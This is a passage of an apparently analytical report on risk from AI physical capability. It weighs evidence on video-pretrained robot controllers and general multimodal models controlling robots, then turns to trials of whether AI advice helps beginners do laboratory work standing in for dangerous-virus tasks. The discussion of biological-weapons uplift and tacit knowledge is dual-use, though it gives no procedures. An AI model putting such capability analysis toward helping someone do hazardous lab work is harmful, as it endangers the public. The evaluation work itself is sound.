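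A fairer test is whether a pretrained model needs fewer examples than an untrained one, or performs better in new situations. Robot training allows this comparison and matters more directly for safety, because a robot controller that reads a video network's internal activity could use physical information in it even if the network's videos show that information inaccurately.

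## Does video pretraining help robots do tasks they were not taught?

Robot trials are a more practical test of a video-trained model than the quality of its videos. A model might blur the hand that closes a door but still guide a robot to push the door in the right place, or it might generate a flawless clip and still misdirect the robot. However, it is harder to tell from robot trials why a robot succeeded.

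### From predicted frames to commands

A world-action model (WAM) can learn from robot logs, which contain both video and commands, and from human video, which usually contains no commands. In *ZimaBlue*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) train one network on both. As in a video generator, the network learns by predicting the velocity $v$, here for both the coming frames and the coming commands. The training error is the sum of two parts:

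$$\text{error} = \lambda_{\text{vid}} \lVert \hat v_{\text{vid}} - v_{\text{vid}} \rVert^2 + \lambda_{\text{act}} \lVert m \odot (\hat v_{\text{act}} - v_{\text{act}}) \rVert^2$$

The two $\lambda$s set how much each part counts. The mask $m$ is 1 for every command the recording includes and 0 for the rest, so footage of a cook, which has no commands, trains only the video part. Both parts share a network, so the network can use what it learned from that footage when it later learns to move an arm.

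ZimaBlue is trained in three stages, starting from Wan2.2, an ordinary video generator. It first learns to predict first-person human video and robot footage, then learns from 6,000 hours of logs from several kinds of robot, and finally from logs of the robot it will control. In use, the large network internally predicts the coming frames. A smaller network takes these predictions and the latest camera images and outputs the robot's commands, so the system never has to generate a finished video.

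*OpenWAM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether robot commands benefit from video prediction by cutting the link between them. On 50 simulated two-armed tasks, the WAM succeeded 92.4% of the time when the part that produces commands could use information from the part that predicts video. Success fell to 87.4% when neither part could use information from the other. It was 87.6% when only the video part could use information from the command part, so the useful information flows from video to action. That information could still be a good description of the present scene rather than a forecast.

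### Twelve household tasks

Wu and colleagues tested ZimaBlue on a real robot arm with 12 tasks that were not in the final stage of training, such as stacking bowls, closing a microwave and moving bread from a toaster to a plate. In four of the tasks, they added flashing lights, clutter or an unfamiliar tablecloth. Each version of the model attempted each task ten times. In one task the robot had to put away three toys, and each toy counted separately.

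| Training before the final stage | 8 ordinary tasks | 4 disturbed tasks | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General video generator only | 46.7% | 15.0% | 36.1% |
| Plus 6,000 hours of robot logs | 57.9% | 22.5% | 46.1% |
| Plus robot logs and 60,000 hours of video | 82.9% | 35.0% | 66.9% |
| Plus robot logs and 120,000 hours of video | 87.9% | 57.5% | 77.8% |

The rise from 36.1% to 77.8% is too large to be luck. With about 120 trials per version, chance alone would typically shift the difference by at most 11 percentage points either way. The smaller gains are less certain. Doubling the video raised success on the disturbed tasks from 14 to 23 out of 40, a gain of 22.5 points with a margin of error of about 21. Results for single tasks are even noisier. The robot never closed the microwave without the extra robot logs, but closed it nine times out of ten once they were added, before the model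 had seen any of the added video. It pressed the toaster switch nine times out of ten with no extra training and eight times with all of it.

The weakest version already started from a general video generator, so the experiment measures what footage of people and robots handling things adds to ordinary video training. The better versions also went through more stages of training, which could explain some of their advantage.

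"Not taught" here means only that nobody demonstrated these tasks in the final stage of training. The pretraining video included a public collection of kitchen recordings, which probably shows people opening appliances and stacking bowls. This is relevant to the worry about hazardous work because it suggests that footage of people doing a job could partly replace demonstrations on the robot.

ZimaBlue did much worse when a new task combined several steps. In RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchens, it completed 50.4% of the multi-step tasks it had trained on and 16.5% of those it hadn't. Two WAMs trained on a similar amount of robot data but far less video completed about 3% of the new tasks. Xiaomi-Robotics-1, a vision-language-action model (VLA) trained on 100,000 hours of real robot data, completed 32.1%. Video is therefore a partial substitute for robot data, and is attractive mainly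 because it costs much less to collect.

### New scenes or new tasks

A robot can fail in a new kitchen because the room looks different or because the job is different. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of the room's appearance by keeping the tasks the same. They trained WAMs on simulated demonstrations in tidy scenes, then tested them in tidy scenes and in scenes with randomised surroundings. Some models had already been trained on 600 hours of other data, which was either all from robots or a mix of 350 hours of human video and 250 hours of robot logs.

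The additional data helped modestly in the tidy scenes and much more in the randomised ones. Robot data alone gave the best results in familiar scenes, while the mixtures did better in unfamiliar ones. Because the tasks were identical, the models had become better at doing the same tasks in changed settings and had not learned new ones. This is what one would expect if human video mainly adds visual variety.

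In *HumanScale*, Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested new tasks and compared human video directly with robot data. They trained one version of a WAM on 5,000 hours of human video and another on 5,000 hours of robot data, then trained each on 1,500 robot demonstrations of 15 tasks. They measured how far each version's predicted commands were from a human operator's, on new recordings of the 15 tasks and on 25 tasks that were not in the demonstrations.

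On the 15 familiar tasks, the error was nearly the same after pretraining on human video (0.0067) as on robot data (0.0071). On the 25 new tasks, it was about 20% lower after human video (0.0204 versus 0.0254). Increasing the human video from 100 to 5,000 hours steadily reduced the error on new tasks, while adding robot data made no consistent difference.

The human and robot datasets were matched by hours, but an hour of human video contains many more actions because people work faster and pause less than teleoperated robots. At 100 hours, the human set had roughly 45,000 recorded movements and the robot set about 8,000. The human clips also came with estimated hand positions converted into robot commands, so the model was learning from labelled movement as well as from video.

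In HumanScale's real-robot tests on three tasks, the model pretrained on human video succeeded 92.5% of the time with familiar objects and 90.0% with new ones, against 40.0% and 0% for the comparison model. The comparison model was plain Wan2.2, without the robot-data pretraining that the abstract seems to imply, so HumanScale did not compare human video with robot data on real robots. Its comparisons with equal amounts of data measure only prediction error, and a controller can predict an operator's commands well on average but still fail at the task.

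### A smaller gain under tighter control

In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of human data while keeping the robot data and the number of training steps fixed, which makes the study a useful check. The full human dataset is about 1,850 hours of egocentric video, annotated with wrist and fingertip positions. They trained a VLA and a WAM on different fractions of it, from 1% to 100%, then trained both further on a simulated humanoid and tested each on 24 tasks, ten times per task.

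The VLA's success rate rose from 38.3% to 43.8%, and the WAM's from 39.6% to 45.4%. In trials, that is 13 more successes out of 240 for the VLA and 14 more for the WAM. If the trials are independent, the standard error of the VLA's gain is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.383 \times 0.617}{240} + \frac{0.438 \times 0.562}{240}} \approx 0.045$$

or 4.5 percentage points. The 95% range is about twice that on either side, so the true gain could be anywhere from a loss of 3 points to an improvement of 14. Pooling the two models narrows the range to roughly −1 to +12. Differences between training runs would widen it again. A study would need about 1,250 trials at each data level to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of this size.

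The success rates alone are therefore weak evidence that more human video helped. Yuan and colleagues found better evidence in prediction error, which they measured over three training runs. On recordings from a real two-armed robot, the error in predicting where the wrist would move fell by 20.2% for the VLA and 18.8% for the WAM. On the simulated humanoid, it fell by 14.6% for the VLA and 9.6% for the WAM.

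Errors in wrist rotation and finger position did not consistently decrease. Yuan and colleagues suggest that hand tracking from video is too imprecise to capture small movements, and that human and robot hands need different adjustments to keep hold of an object. In this study, human data taught the models more about where to move the hand than about what to do with the fingers.

Variety seems to have mattered more than volume. When the researchers replaced the mixed collection with a similar number of hours from a single source, the wrist error was 2.8 to 5.7 times as high. They caution that the robot data also differed in this comparison, so variety may not explain the whole gap.

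The experiments behind ZimaBlue's 42 points and EgoStudy's 5 or 6 differ in almost every respect, so the results don't necessarily conflict. ZimaBlue used up to 65 times as much video, had a separate stage for video prediction, and tested tasks that the final training left out. EgoStudy's robot had multi-fingered hands and had seen demonstrations. The size of the video network may also matter, though the evidence is mixed. EgoStudy's main WAM used a 14-billion-parameter generator, and a version with the 5-billion-parameter Wan2.2 gained little from more human data. But ZimaBlue and HumanScale both started from Wan2.2 and report large gains.

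### Watching hands or tracking them

Egocentric data can teach a robot in two ways. The robot can learn how scenes change from the video frames and, if the data includes hand tracking, which movements people made. Learning from hand tracking is ordinary imitation, with demonstrations from a human instead of a robot, and doesn't require video prediction.

The VLA in *EgoStudy* never predicts a frame, yet it gained about as much from the human data as the WAM did. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) also trained a VLA, first on 20,854 hours of egocentric video with tracked wrists and fingers, then on demonstrations of tasks such as sorting cards and unscrewing bottle caps. As the human data increased from 1,000 to 20,000 hours, the error in predicting human hand movements fell in an almost perfectly straight line against the logarithm of the hours, and the robot completed more of its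 tasks.

EgoScale also reports that its model learned to fold shirts from one demonstration, with an average success rate of up to 88%. Before that, the model had gone through a middle training stage with 50 hours of human data and 4 hours of robot data from matching tabletop scenes. That stage included other folding tasks, so folding shirts was a new variation on a known skill.

These results show that robots can learn skills from human recordings, but they are not evidence of what video prediction teaches. Wu and colleagues class Google's original Gemini Robotics and NVIDIA's GR00T N1 as VLAs, so the successes of those robots are little evidence about video models either.

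*GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separated the two kinds of teaching within a single WAM by adding 7,831 hours of human data to its training one layer at a time, while keeping the amount of training the same. The robot then used multi-fingered hands to attempt four tasks it had seen demonstrated, including dealing cards and picking up eggs, with 20 trials each.

| Human data in pretraining | Full success | Average progress |
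|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 69.4% |
| Video only | 52.5% | 70.5% |
| Video and arm movements | 56.3% | 76.8% |
| Video, arm and finger movements | 65.0% | 87.5% |

Video alone added 2 successes in 80 trials. Adding labels for arm movements brought 3 more, and labels for finger movements another 7. The margin of error for each step is about 15 percentage points, or 12 successes, so these results don't prove that video alone was useless. But the progress score, which gives credit for partly finished tasks, also rose at each step, mostly when movement labels were added.

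This only partly agrees with EgoStudy's finding. Both studies suggest that finger skills are hard to learn from footage, but Ma, Wang and colleagues found that finger labels helped after they converted the labels to the joints of a robot hand and discarded unreliable tracking. The obstacle may be poor labels more than any limit on what robots can learn from human recordings. If so, better hand tracking would make existing footage more useful for robots without any advance in video prediction.

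ZimaBlue is still the best evidence that video without movement labels can help, because its first stage used no commands. Its robot had a simple gripper and faced tasks without demonstrations, while the robot in GigaWorld-Policy-0.6 had fingers and was given demonstrations. Unlabelled video may help most with recognising what to do in an unfamiliar scene, and least with the fine movements of a task that someone has already shown the robot. No study has yet varied both the type of hand and the availability of demonstrations in one experiment.

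Even with all the labels, dexterity is limited. On the 50 core tasks of HandsOn, a simulated benchmark for robot hands, GigaWorld-Policy-0.6 had the highest success rate of the models compared, 30.6%. A leading VLA, π0.5, scored 24.9%, and GPT-6, a general model controlling the robot directly, scored 5.2%.

### Better control without better physics

A robot can improve without learning anything more about how objects behave. Wu and colleagues compared ZimaBlue with a version that lacked its small, fast network. Both used the same video pretraining, but the version without the network carried out longer sequences of commands before looking at the scene again. It succeeded in 63.9% of trials overall, compared with 77.8% for the full system. On the disturbed tasks, the rates were 30.0% and 57.5%, a larger gain than doubling the amount of video had produced.

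The fast network was trained separately on robot logs, so its speed may not fully explain the high success rate. But a controller that detects a slipping bowl sooner can correct its grip without having predicted the slip, so a high success rate could come from either frequent feedback or good prediction.

Another possibility is that the robot predicts the desired result, then works out the commands that would produce it. Wang and colleagues tested this by changing the order in which their WAM removed noise from video and commands. If the commands depended on the predicted video, finishing the video first should have helped. But removing noise from both together worked at least as well as every schedule that put one ahead of the other. A separate design that generated the whole video before choosing commands succeeded 88.0% of the time, compared with 92.4% for the joint design.

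GigaWorld-Policy-0.6 predicts video during training but skips this step when the robot acts, and it computes the robot's commands without access to future frames. Wang and colleagues interpret their results as support for the view that video prediction helps mainly by improving the network's internal description of the scene. That description could still include physical information, such as an object's direction and speed. The experiments are evidence against the idea that robots succeed by explicitly generating future frames, but they don't show how much the network has learned about motion.

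In one simulated task, ZimaBlue had to put a container holding a chicken drumstick into a freezer. A version without video pretraining reached for the drumstick, missed, and carried on as if it had succeeded. ZimaBlue picked up the container. In this single example, ZimaBlue's advantage was in interpreting the instruction and tracking progress, neither of which requires predicting how a container will move.

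Moving the camera changes the whole picture but leaves the physics the same. On LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark, ZimaBlue succeeded 98.0% of the time under new lighting but only 58.1% from new camera positions. After training on examples that included such changes, it reached 95.4% from new positions. Wu and colleagues attribute the earlier weakness to a lack of varied viewpoints in the pretraining data. A model that knows about objects in space should depend less on the camera's position, so this result favours the explanation that much of what the robot can do comes from having seen similar views in training.

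There is also some evidence that learned dynamics help. Yuan and colleagues report that *EgoWAM* found human video transferred better to two-armed robots when the model predicted three-dimensional motion or visual features instead of pixels. If transfer depended only on variety of appearance, the choice of what to predict should matter less. However, three-dimensional motion also describes how people habitually move their hands, so the better transfer could come from copying those habits.

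The disturbances in these robot tests are mostly changes to lighting, backgrounds, camera positions and the arrangement of objects. None deliberately changes an object's weight or friction without changing its appearance. A better test would give the robot two boxes that look identical, one much heavier than the other, and let it feel or see the result of a first push. A controller that has learned how force, weight and movement are related would adjust its second push, even for weights outside its training data, while one that relies on habit would repeat the first. Running this test with and without video pretraining, with equally fast feedback in both cases, would show whether the robot had learned that relation from video.

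## Do general multimodal models reach physical skill by another route?

General multimodal models, which take in text and images and can write code, did much better than video generators on FlipTest. If the general models can also control robots, a separate video model adds less to any risk.

OpenAI released one of these models, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3, 2026. The following week, an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and had it paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). More systematic tests soon followed.

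### Steering a robot move by move

In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran more than 2,000 trials in which GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot without any robot-specific model. At each turn, the model receives camera images, the robot's current position and a record of earlier moves. It replies with numbers for how far to shift the gripper (at most 20 cm), how far to turn it (at most 90°) and how wide to open it. Ordinary control software carries out the move and returns new images.

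| Test | Without demonstrations | With demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0 (two simulated arms) | Not tested | 76.0% |
| RoboDojo (42 varied simulated tasks) | Not tested | 26.92% |
| RoboCasa GR1 (simulated robot with fingered hands) | Not tested | 18.96% |
| LIBERO-GeoMotion (simulated tasks needing exact geometry) | 11.1% | 50.0% |
| Real two-armed robot | 40% | 80% |

The paper describes its benchmark results as zero-shot because nobody retrained the model. But for the first three tests, the prompt included demonstrations of the task, with video frames, written steps and recorded robot movements. The 40% success rate on real hardware was truly zero-shot, but it comes from only 10 successes in 25 trials, so the underlying rate could be from about 23% to 59%. The robot put a block in a bowl in all five attempts but never grasped a mango that was wider than its gripper in one direction.

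Zhou and colleagues also varied what the demonstrations contained, running 50 simulated trials for each version. The model succeeded in 64% of trials both with no demonstration and with video frames alone. Written steps alone raised this to 78%, and frames, steps and recorded movements together raised it to 86%. With so few trials, only gaps of about 18 points or more are clearly larger than chance would produce, so the 14-point gain from written steps is uncertain. Still, video frames gave no measurable help until the model also received the movements. Similarly, in robot training, labels for hand movements helped more than the video itself.

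Touch made a larger difference. On five tasks that depend on contact, the model succeeded 14% of the time with cameras alone and 50% when it also received the measured forces as written numbers. Pictures from the touch sensors helped less, raising success to 30%. A general model can therefore use information about force that ordinary video doesn't contain, if a sensor measures it.

### Failures and delays

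GPT-6 Astra was better at understanding a task than at carrying it out. Across the study's five established benchmarks, it succeeded in 73% of trials on tasks that tested understanding of instructions and 36% of trials on tasks that required precision. The two sets of tasks were different, so part of the gap may reflect a difference in difficulty.

Many failures occurred because the model did not anticipate the effects of a move. In one simulated task, it opened a drawer to put a bowl inside, but the open drawer blocked its access to the bowl. On the real robot, it turned the wrist so far while holding a block that the joint reached its limit before the block could go into its cup. It also knocked over a shelf while rearranging the objects on it.

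*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a report by a separate research team, found a similar divide on eight real robots. The model succeeded in 17 of 18 attempts to pick up and place rigid objects, but in none of its 11 attempts to insert a plug. It also misjudged its own results. In a simulated task, it concluded that a mug was hanging on a peg because the handle and the peg overlapped in the camera image.

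The model is also slow. Zhou and colleagues measured an average of 7.8 minutes per attempt on one benchmark and 28.4 minutes on RoboDojo, roughly nine to ten times as long as a family of vision-language-action models (VLAs) took. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) describes tests by the robotics company Galbot in which a 30-second walk needed 250 calls to the model at about 40 seconds each, or more than two and a half hours in total. The simulator had to keep pausing during that time, which a real robot can't do in mid-step.

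### Learning by practice

In November, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reported results for newer models controlling a simulated humanoid with three-fingered hands. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and details.

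OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, compared with 43 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 41 for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor, and walking to a goal, at which every model succeeded. Those four tasks account for 40 of its successes, so it succeeded in only 21 of the other 60 episodes. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes across all the models.

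The practice attempts let each model learn from its own interventions. The model keeps what it learns in notes and programs, and its network doesn't change. The benchmark doesn't show how much of the 61% came from practice, general reasoning or earlier training.

The October results already describe an outdated model. On 16 tasks with a real two-armed robot, the company XDOF scored GPT-6 Astra at 19.6% and, two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra at 41.2%, according to the Chinese outlet 量子位 in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, which no earlier model had managed in that test.

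### Why the scores can't be ranked

It would be a mistake to conclude from 76.0%, 61% and 26.92% that GPT-6 Astra is best with two simulated arms, or that GPT-6.2 Astra has more than doubled its RoboDojo performance. The tasks differ, and so do the help, the time allowed and the definition of success. Even one model on one benchmark can produce very different scores:

| GPT-6 Astra's setup on RoboDojo | Success |
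|---|---|
| Direct control, no demonstrations | 15.6% |
| Demonstrations, in Zhou and colleagues' tests | 26.9% |
| Demonstrations, in the other team's tests | 29.7% |
| Demonstrations, with a VLA suggesting moves | 54.2% |
| Demonstrations and up to ten times as many steps | 81.9% |

The extra steps let the model notice failed moves and try again, but attempts then took more than three hours on average. The research team warns that real robots can't retry as freely, because repeated contact can damage equipment.

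The protocol can also change which kind of system appears to be ahead. GPT-6 Astra scored 76.0% on RoboTwin 2.0, higher than the 66.8% that Zhou and colleagues measured for OpenWAM-α, a world-action model (WAM). But OpenWAM-α scores 93.6% on the same benchmark when its training includes demonstrations in randomised scenes.

The company Playground tries to get around the problem by comparing systems only with others on the same benchmark and combining the results into a rating, much as chess federations do. If two systems' ratings differ by $d$ points, the odds that the higher-rated one scores better are

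$$\text{odds} = 10^{\,d/400}$$

*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) rates GPT-6.2 Astra at 2051 and π0, a leading VLA from 2024, at about 1250, which implies odds of about 100 to 1 that Astra would beat π0. General models hold the top two places, ahead of every dedicated robot controller. But the rating measures how often one system beats another, so a highly rated system can still fail most tasks. On the hardest tasks in one real-robot benchmark, the leading general model finishes one in ten, at about $115 per success.

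### Controllers with and without a video generator

According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the argument for starting from video is that a vision-language-action model (VLA) learns about physics only from robot commands. *DiT4DiT* (2026) proposes, as a hypothesis, that video generators are a fundamentally better basis for control.

Comparisons on the same tasks give limited support to the idea that general multimodal models reach physical skill by another route. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of the starting model. It applies one training recipe to a vision-language model (VLM), still-image generators and a video generator. The version based on FLUX.2, a still-image generator, scored highest on RoboTwin 2.0, at 93.1%. However, the recipe's training error includes a "foresight" term as well as one for robot commands.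 The result therefore suggests that the starting model doesn't need to be trained on video, but not that learning to predict what comes next is unnecessary.

*CogACT2* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also describes a VLA that isn't trained to predict future images. The model has 2.4 billion parameters and no video generator. It scored 95.3% on RoboTwin 2.0, compared with 94.1% for ABot-M0.5, the best WAM in the paper's comparison. On RoboDojo it scored 26.5%, compared with 32.3% for VPP2, a video-based controller about eight times its size. Many of the rival models' scores were reported by their own developers, so small differences mean little.

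Scores vary much more within each family than between the two families' best members. When controllers were trained only on tidy RoboTwin scenes and tested on randomised ones, the systems with WAM in their names scored between 1.9% and 68.3%, and VLAs scored between 20.7% and 74.0%. We can therefore infer little about how well a controller will work from the fact that it starts from a video generator.

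Liang and colleagues also ran real-robot trials in which every controller received the same final training data. CogACT2 completed a tea-pouring task 93.3% of the time, compared with 66.7% for InternW0-Δ, which draws on pretrained video representations. CogACT2 unscrewed bottle caps in 53.3% of attempts, while InternW0-Δ never succeeded. But the controllers had different earlier training, and CogACT2's own developers ran the test.

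CogACT2 did learn from video in another form, since about one in 19 of its pretraining samples came from hand movements that software had extracted from first-person footage. Liang and colleagues credit this data for the success with bottle caps, because a version without pretraining failed every time. But that version also lacked the robot demonstrations and the 24 million still images that the developers had converted into practice movements, so the comparison can't show what the hand data contributed. The result is at least consistent with Yuan and colleagues' finding that a VLA gained about as much from tracked human hands as a WAM did.

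### What a separate video model could add

A dedicated controller is clearly faster than a general model. CogACT2 takes 93 milliseconds to plan 30 movements, while GPT-6 Astra can take most of a minute to choose one. This speed doesn't depend on a video generator, since CogACT2 doesn't have one. Skill with robot hands doesn't depend on one either. On RoboCasa GR1, OpenWAM-α scored 60.5%, about three times GPT-6 Astra's score, but starVLA-OFT, a VLA without a video generator, scored 57.3%. Both models' lead over GPT-6 Astra probably comes mostly from training on demonstrations with those particular hands.

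A general model and a fast controller can also work together. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a pretrained controller. On RoboDojo, the VLA π0.5 succeeded 6.9% of the time on its own, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded 15.6% of the time on its own. When Astra reviewed and corrected the VLA's proposed moves, success rose to 25.8%. A WAM could replace the VLA, but this experiment didn't include one.

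A video model might help general models most by predicting what a move will do, since they often fail to predict this themselves. A simpler tool already provides some of this help. In Zhang, Huang and colleagues' *World Action Agent* (2026), the program shows a VLM a transparent image of the robot in the position the VLM has proposed and reports whether the robot can get there. The VLM can then revise the move before the robot makes it. This system succeeded 75.6% of the time on LIBERO-Pro, a benchmark of altered household tasks, ahead of the VLAs in the comparison. The preview shows where the robot will be but not whether a cup will tip when the robot touches it. A video model could in principle predict that, but the benchmarks in earlier sections suggest that current video models often predict contact badly.

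A video model's contribution can also be hard to see. *W2A* (2026) uses a separate video model to train a robot controller, then discards the video model before the robot is deployed, so someone who examined only the finished controller would miss the video model's role.

The same problem is larger for GPT-6 Astra and the other closed models, because their developers don't publish their training data, which may include a great deal of video and possibly robot recordings. Playground found that GPT-6.2 Astra is rated 382 points higher than its coding ability predicts, which multiplies its odds of beating a rival by nine. Playground believes developers are training their models specifically for robots, but says public results can't identify the cause of the gap. The success of general models therefore doesn't show that physical skill can arise without video.

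In estimating how much risk a separate video model adds, where a general model's physical skill came from matters less than whether people can use it. Anyone with access to the general model can already use its abilities, even if they came from video. None of these studies makes the fair comparison, which is between the general model alone and the same model with a video model added.

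## Does AI advice help beginners do real laboratory work?

A model's knowledge can also have physical effects when a person follows its advice. Researchers have tested this by giving general AI models to people with little or no laboratory experience. Nobody appears to have published such a trial of a video model, so the evidence concerns models that answer mostly in text. It still shows how hard it is to turn a model's knowledge into finished laboratory work, and how much beginners already rely on ordinary instructional video.

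### Answering questions about a laboratory

By early 2025, AI models had overtaken experts on written questions. OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialities in the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virus experiments, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The test is hard because each question lists several statements and gives full credit only for picking out every true one. With five statements, a random guess has a 1 in 32 chance of success. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts who had the internet but no AI, and up to 30 minutes per question, got about 22% right.

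Unlike someone taking the test, a beginner at the bench has no written question to answer and may not notice that anything is wrong. The answer may also depend on tacit knowledge, such as a practised movement or a judgement by eye. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) traces the idea in the natural sciences to Michael Polanyi, who argued that science depends on learned practices and unspoken standards as well as explicit methods. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, argues that people learn laboratory skills through hands-on mentoring and can't learn them by reading.

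Critics reply that the term "tacit knowledge" covers skills that have little in common. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) want evaluators to stop treating tacit knowledge as a barrier at all. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, they argue that tacit knowledge consists of separate abilities and that an AI model may be able to put useful advice about each one into words.

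In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak distinguish basic bench skills, which they think people can learn in days to months, from expert judgement, which takes years. They say the question is which of the two a harmful outcome would require. They note that US universities awarded about 131,500 biology degrees in 2022. Basic skill is therefore common, but those graduates had teachers, and someone working in secret may not.

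Revill and Jefferson take a middle position, arguing that information technology has partly eroded the barrier. Online video may have contributed to this.

### 153 beginners, eight weeks

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the largest trial, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The research nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Half came from biological fields, so many of these beginners already knew some biology.

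In the trial, 77 randomly chosen participants could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use only the internet. Filters blocked the second group's access to chatbots and the AI summaries in search engines. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

Each participant worked alone on five laboratory tasks for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The tasks stood in for work with dangerous viruses but used low-risk materials. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They chose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try again as often as they liked. Scientists checked each sample against a fixed standard without knowing which group it came from. The main measure, registered in advance, was how many participants completed all three of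 the tasks the researchers considered central.

Before the trial's results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report a median forecast of 12% completion without AI and 27% with it in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Virologists were the furthest off, forecasting 30% and 40%.

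In fact, 5 of the 76 people without AI finished (6.6%), and so did 4 of the 77 with AI (5.2%).

### What nine completions can rule out

The difference between the groups had a P value of 0.759. This means that if AI made no difference and the nine completions fell at random across the two groups, four or more would land in the AI group 75.9% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 76% probability that AI has no effect.

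The ratio of the two completion rates is

$$\frac{4/77}{5/76} = 0.79$$

with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So the data are compatible with AI cutting a beginner's chance of finishing by three quarters, and also with AI multiplying it by two and a half. Two more completions in the AI group would have put it ahead.

The table keeps the internet group's result fixed at 5 of 76 and shows what other results in the AI group would have meant.

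| AI-group completions, out of 77 | Rate | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5% | The actual result |
| 6 | 8% | AI group slightly ahead |
| 9 or 10 | 12% | AI doubles the odds of finishing |
| 13 | 17% | Fewest completions that would pass the usual 5% significance test |
| 21 | 27% | The median forecast |
| 31 | 40% | The rate Hong and colleagues assumed when planning the trial |

The trial is good evidence against the bottom two rows. With four completions out of 77, the true rate is probably between 2% and 13%, well below what most forecasters expected. The trial provides little evidence against a doubling, because Hong and colleagues calculate that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting one. They had planned for 19% of the internet group to finish, and far fewer did. A trial would need roughly 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 6% to 12%.

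The plausible effects range from about 10 percentage points worse to 7 points better. A 7-point improvement would hardly change one beginner's chance of success, but it would matter if many people were trying and a single success did great harm.

Participants worked in a laboratory that was already equipped and stocked, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. Hong and colleagues say the results do not show that a participant could set up a laboratory or carry out a whole project independently.

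### Signs of help along the way

The AI group did better on most of the smaller measures, including success rates on four of the five tasks. On one of those tasks, 53 of 77 people succeeded with AI and 42 of 76 without it (P = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 51 of 64 succeeded with AI and 40 of 64 without it (P = 0.025).

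This is the trial's best evidence that AI helped, but it has two weaknesses. Testing several tasks makes it more likely that at least one will have a low P value by chance, and counting only people who kept attending can distort a randomized comparison if AI affected who stayed.

Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. Active Site's summary counts 16 out of 17. These results are not independent, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also completed the first four. If AI only helped more people get started, the AI group would still tend to be ahead at every later step. Getting started is still a real benefit, and someone with more than eight weeks might turn it into a finished result.

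After seeing the data, the researchers fitted a statistical model that pools all five tasks and allows for differences between people. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the effect has an 85.5% probability of being positive.

Small benefits on each task could still combine into a larger one. Active Site notes that the chance of completing all three central tasks is the product of the chances for each. If AI raised each chance by a fifth, the chance of completing all three would rise by a factor of $1.2^3 \approx 1.7$. With a starting chance of 6.6%, about nine out of 77 people would then complete all three, an increase this trial would probably not have detected.

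### Both groups had video

Both the internet group and the AI group could watch YouTube, and both rated it their most helpful resource. People in the AI group rated it above any single AI model, even though they used AI more often than any single website, sending an average of 23 messages a day.

The trial therefore compared AI plus instructional video with instructional video alone. A fair baseline for a video model should also include instructional video, because a model that could only show a typical version of a technique would add little to a YouTube search. To be more useful than a recording, it would have to respond to what had happened in the user's own experiment.

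The ratings don't show how much video raised anyone's chances, because every participant had access to it. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration may convey some bench skills better than text does. That is plausible, but people sometimes misjudge what helped them. Also, on the one task with enough successes to check, the researchers found no sign that AI's effect depended on how much someone used YouTube.

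Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants with access to AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

### Ten beginners at Los Alamos

In an earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, Romero-Severson and colleagues first gave volunteers a version of ChatGPT that took in video, sound and text. They expected untrained people to prefer spoken and visual guidance.

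The volunteers mostly found the assistant distracting and went back to the text. Some said it interrupted them with too many questions, and some had trouble getting the camera to show their workspace. The assistant also invented details of the equipment. It so often told people to press a red button on machines without one that the researchers named the fault the "red-button problem".

They replaced it with ChatGPT o1, which people used by typing. The switch seemed to fix the problem of invented buttons, but users complained that o1's long answers slowed them down.

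The pilot involved ten employees with no laboratory experience. Five had o1 and the internet, and the other five had only the internet. Each had two attempts at a common three-day procedure.

| Result | Internet only | ChatGPT o1 and internet |
|---|---|---|
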